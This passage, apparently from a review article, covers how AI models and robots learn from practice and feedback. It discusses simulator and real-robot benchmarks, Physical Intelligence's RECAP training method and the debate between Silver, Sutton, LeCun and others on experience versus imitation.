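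The scored episodes all follow practice, so the total of 61 reflects both what the model already knew and what it learned in the simulator. Berman and colleagues separated the two by looking at successive attempts. In TwinFlipper and a pendulum-balancing task, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first try, but the newer ones improved more on later tries, so their advantage was mostly in learning from what had just happened. One recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, was an exception, as many of its first attempts at the pendulum were already better. None of the models had seen TwinFlipper before, so they could not have recalled published solutions to it.

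A test on the RoboColiseum simulation platform directly examined the effect of feedback by removing it, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. Without information about how far its movements had missed their targets, the model's success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and it needed an average of 35.6 planning decisions instead of 16.7. Without a record of its earlier steps, it put a block into a box in two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures, it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the repetition shows that the record had helped the model avoid repeating failed actions.

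Words could sometimes replace this feedback. In another task on the platform, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After an instruction to hold the handles was added to the prompt, it lifted the pot properly with both hands.

Models also use actions to gather information. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the model deliberately moved its camera to get the view it needed for its next action. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in its own compact notation while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with unfamiliar rules. These results do not show that the model learned how to experiment through its own actions, since this can also be learned from recordings, as Lampinen and colleagues' clone did.

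Such experiments are harder to run on real robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* points out that GPT-6 Astra could often raise its success rate in simulation by taking more steps, but that safety, mechanical limits and the need to keep up with events restrict this on real machines. Precise contact is also difficult. In one test described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), the model put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Separate software calculated the joint movements, so the model only had to specify where the gripper should go.

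Language models are quickly getting better at controlling robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots rose from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. The scores don't show whether OpenAI achieved these gains with more recordings, more reinforcement learning or better training on images.

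### Robots that imitate first and practise later

The robotics company Physical Intelligence made the effect of practice easier to see by measuring a robot before and after it. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, began with a vision-language-action model and tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Their method, RECAP, then works as follows:

1. Train the model to imitate demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
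2. Let the robot attempt the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. Train a second network to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. Use these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative", and count all the expert's corrections as positive.
5. Train the model to reproduce the actions together with their labels, then ask it for "positive" actions when the robot works.

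Suppose that the second network expects 40 more steps and, ten steps later, expects another 20. The robot has used 10 steps to get 20 steps closer to success. With a reward of −1 per step, the advantage is

$$A=-10+(-20)-(-40)=10,$$

and the action gets a positive label if this is above the threshold for the task.

The last stage of training maximises

$$\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)+\alpha\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell),$$

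where $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ is the instruction, $I_t$ is the label and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. This is the log-probability from behavioural cloning with a label added to the input. The reward affects training only through the labels, so the model can learn from its failures without imitating them later.

Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour in the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut their failure rates by more than half. Part of the increase in successes per hour probably came from speed. If failures fell from 20 to 10 per cent, for example, successes per attempt would rise by only an eighth. Human demonstrators control the robot remotely, and their recordings do not show how fast it could work on its own.

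The trained robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. *Physical AI* (2026) argues that a robot has improved on its demonstrations only if the gain persists in independent tests and under physical disturbances. Folding clothes in a new home is a step towards such a test.

This is good evidence that a robot can improve after imitation, but the practice combined rewards, the robot's own mistakes and expert corrections similar to those in DAgger. None of the six baselines Amin and colleagues list received an equal amount of extra demonstrations in place of the practice. Two baselines learned from the same practice data with other methods, and RECAP clearly outperformed one of them, PPO. As in the text environments, the result depended on both the experience and how the model learned from it.

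### The public debate about experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, argue that agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own actions and observations. Their reasons are that high-quality human data are running out and that imitation alone cannot take agents far beyond human knowledge. They also argue that rewards should come from consequences, such as exam results for a teaching agent, because someone who judges an action in advance may reject a better idea than their own.

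One of Silver and Sutton's examples is AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and produced about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof supports their claim that experience can extend human knowledge, but it also shows how useful that knowledge is as a starting point. The espresso robot's rewards also came from consequences in Silver and Sutton's sense, because people judged its attempts after seeing how they ended.

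Sutton goes further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. Imitating text gives the model no goal about the world, and without a goal, there is no ground truth about which action was right.

Sutton's argument is a fair criticism of cloning actions, because that objective doesn't depend on the outcome. Li and colleagues' aimless Othello model illustrates his point about goals. But a model can learn passively from recorded outcomes, as the Qwen Team's model did when it learned to predict recorded replies, which provided a ground truth. That model could already use tools, so prediction may have relied on goals it had learned earlier. Sutton's argument therefore gives a good reason to train on consequences, but a weaker reason to think that the learner must cause them.

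Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks text is not enough, but puts less emphasis on trial and error. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes an agent with a world model that it learns largely by observation. The agent uses this model to predict the results of possible sequences of actions, then chooses the sequence with the best predicted outcome. The model predicts an abstract summary of the next state rather than every detail, so it doesn't have to predict the position of each leaf on a tree.

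Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested this idea in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recorded robot movements. The model could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. The result supports LeCun's view that observation can supply much of what a robot needs, at least for simple tasks. The model still needed recordings of robot actions, because ordinary video does not show how a robot's arm responds to commands.

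Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on an index of robot control, ahead of every purpose-built system. This makes it harder to argue that robots need an architecture like LeCun's. These models also learn from images, so the result does not refute his objection to text alone. They may also contain world models that nobody built in, as Richens and colleagues' theorem implies for sufficiently competent agents.

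Others reply to Sutton that pre-training supplies most of what practice then refines. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares pre-training to a crude version of evolution, since animals also start learning with brains that evolution has already shaped. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and then RL in simulation.

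Experiments with Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text and Qwen3-4B in ScienceWorld support this order of training, because in both, RL achieved far more when the model had already learned from text or recordings. But "refines" may be too weak a word for what practice adds, since practice more than doubled the espresso robot's output.

But pre-training is not always necessary. AlphaZero, another of Silver's programs, was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. It could play millions of games in a perfect simulator, and every game ended with a clear result. A robot that needs minutes for each attempt at folding a shirt cannot practise on that scale, so it has much more to gain from recordings.
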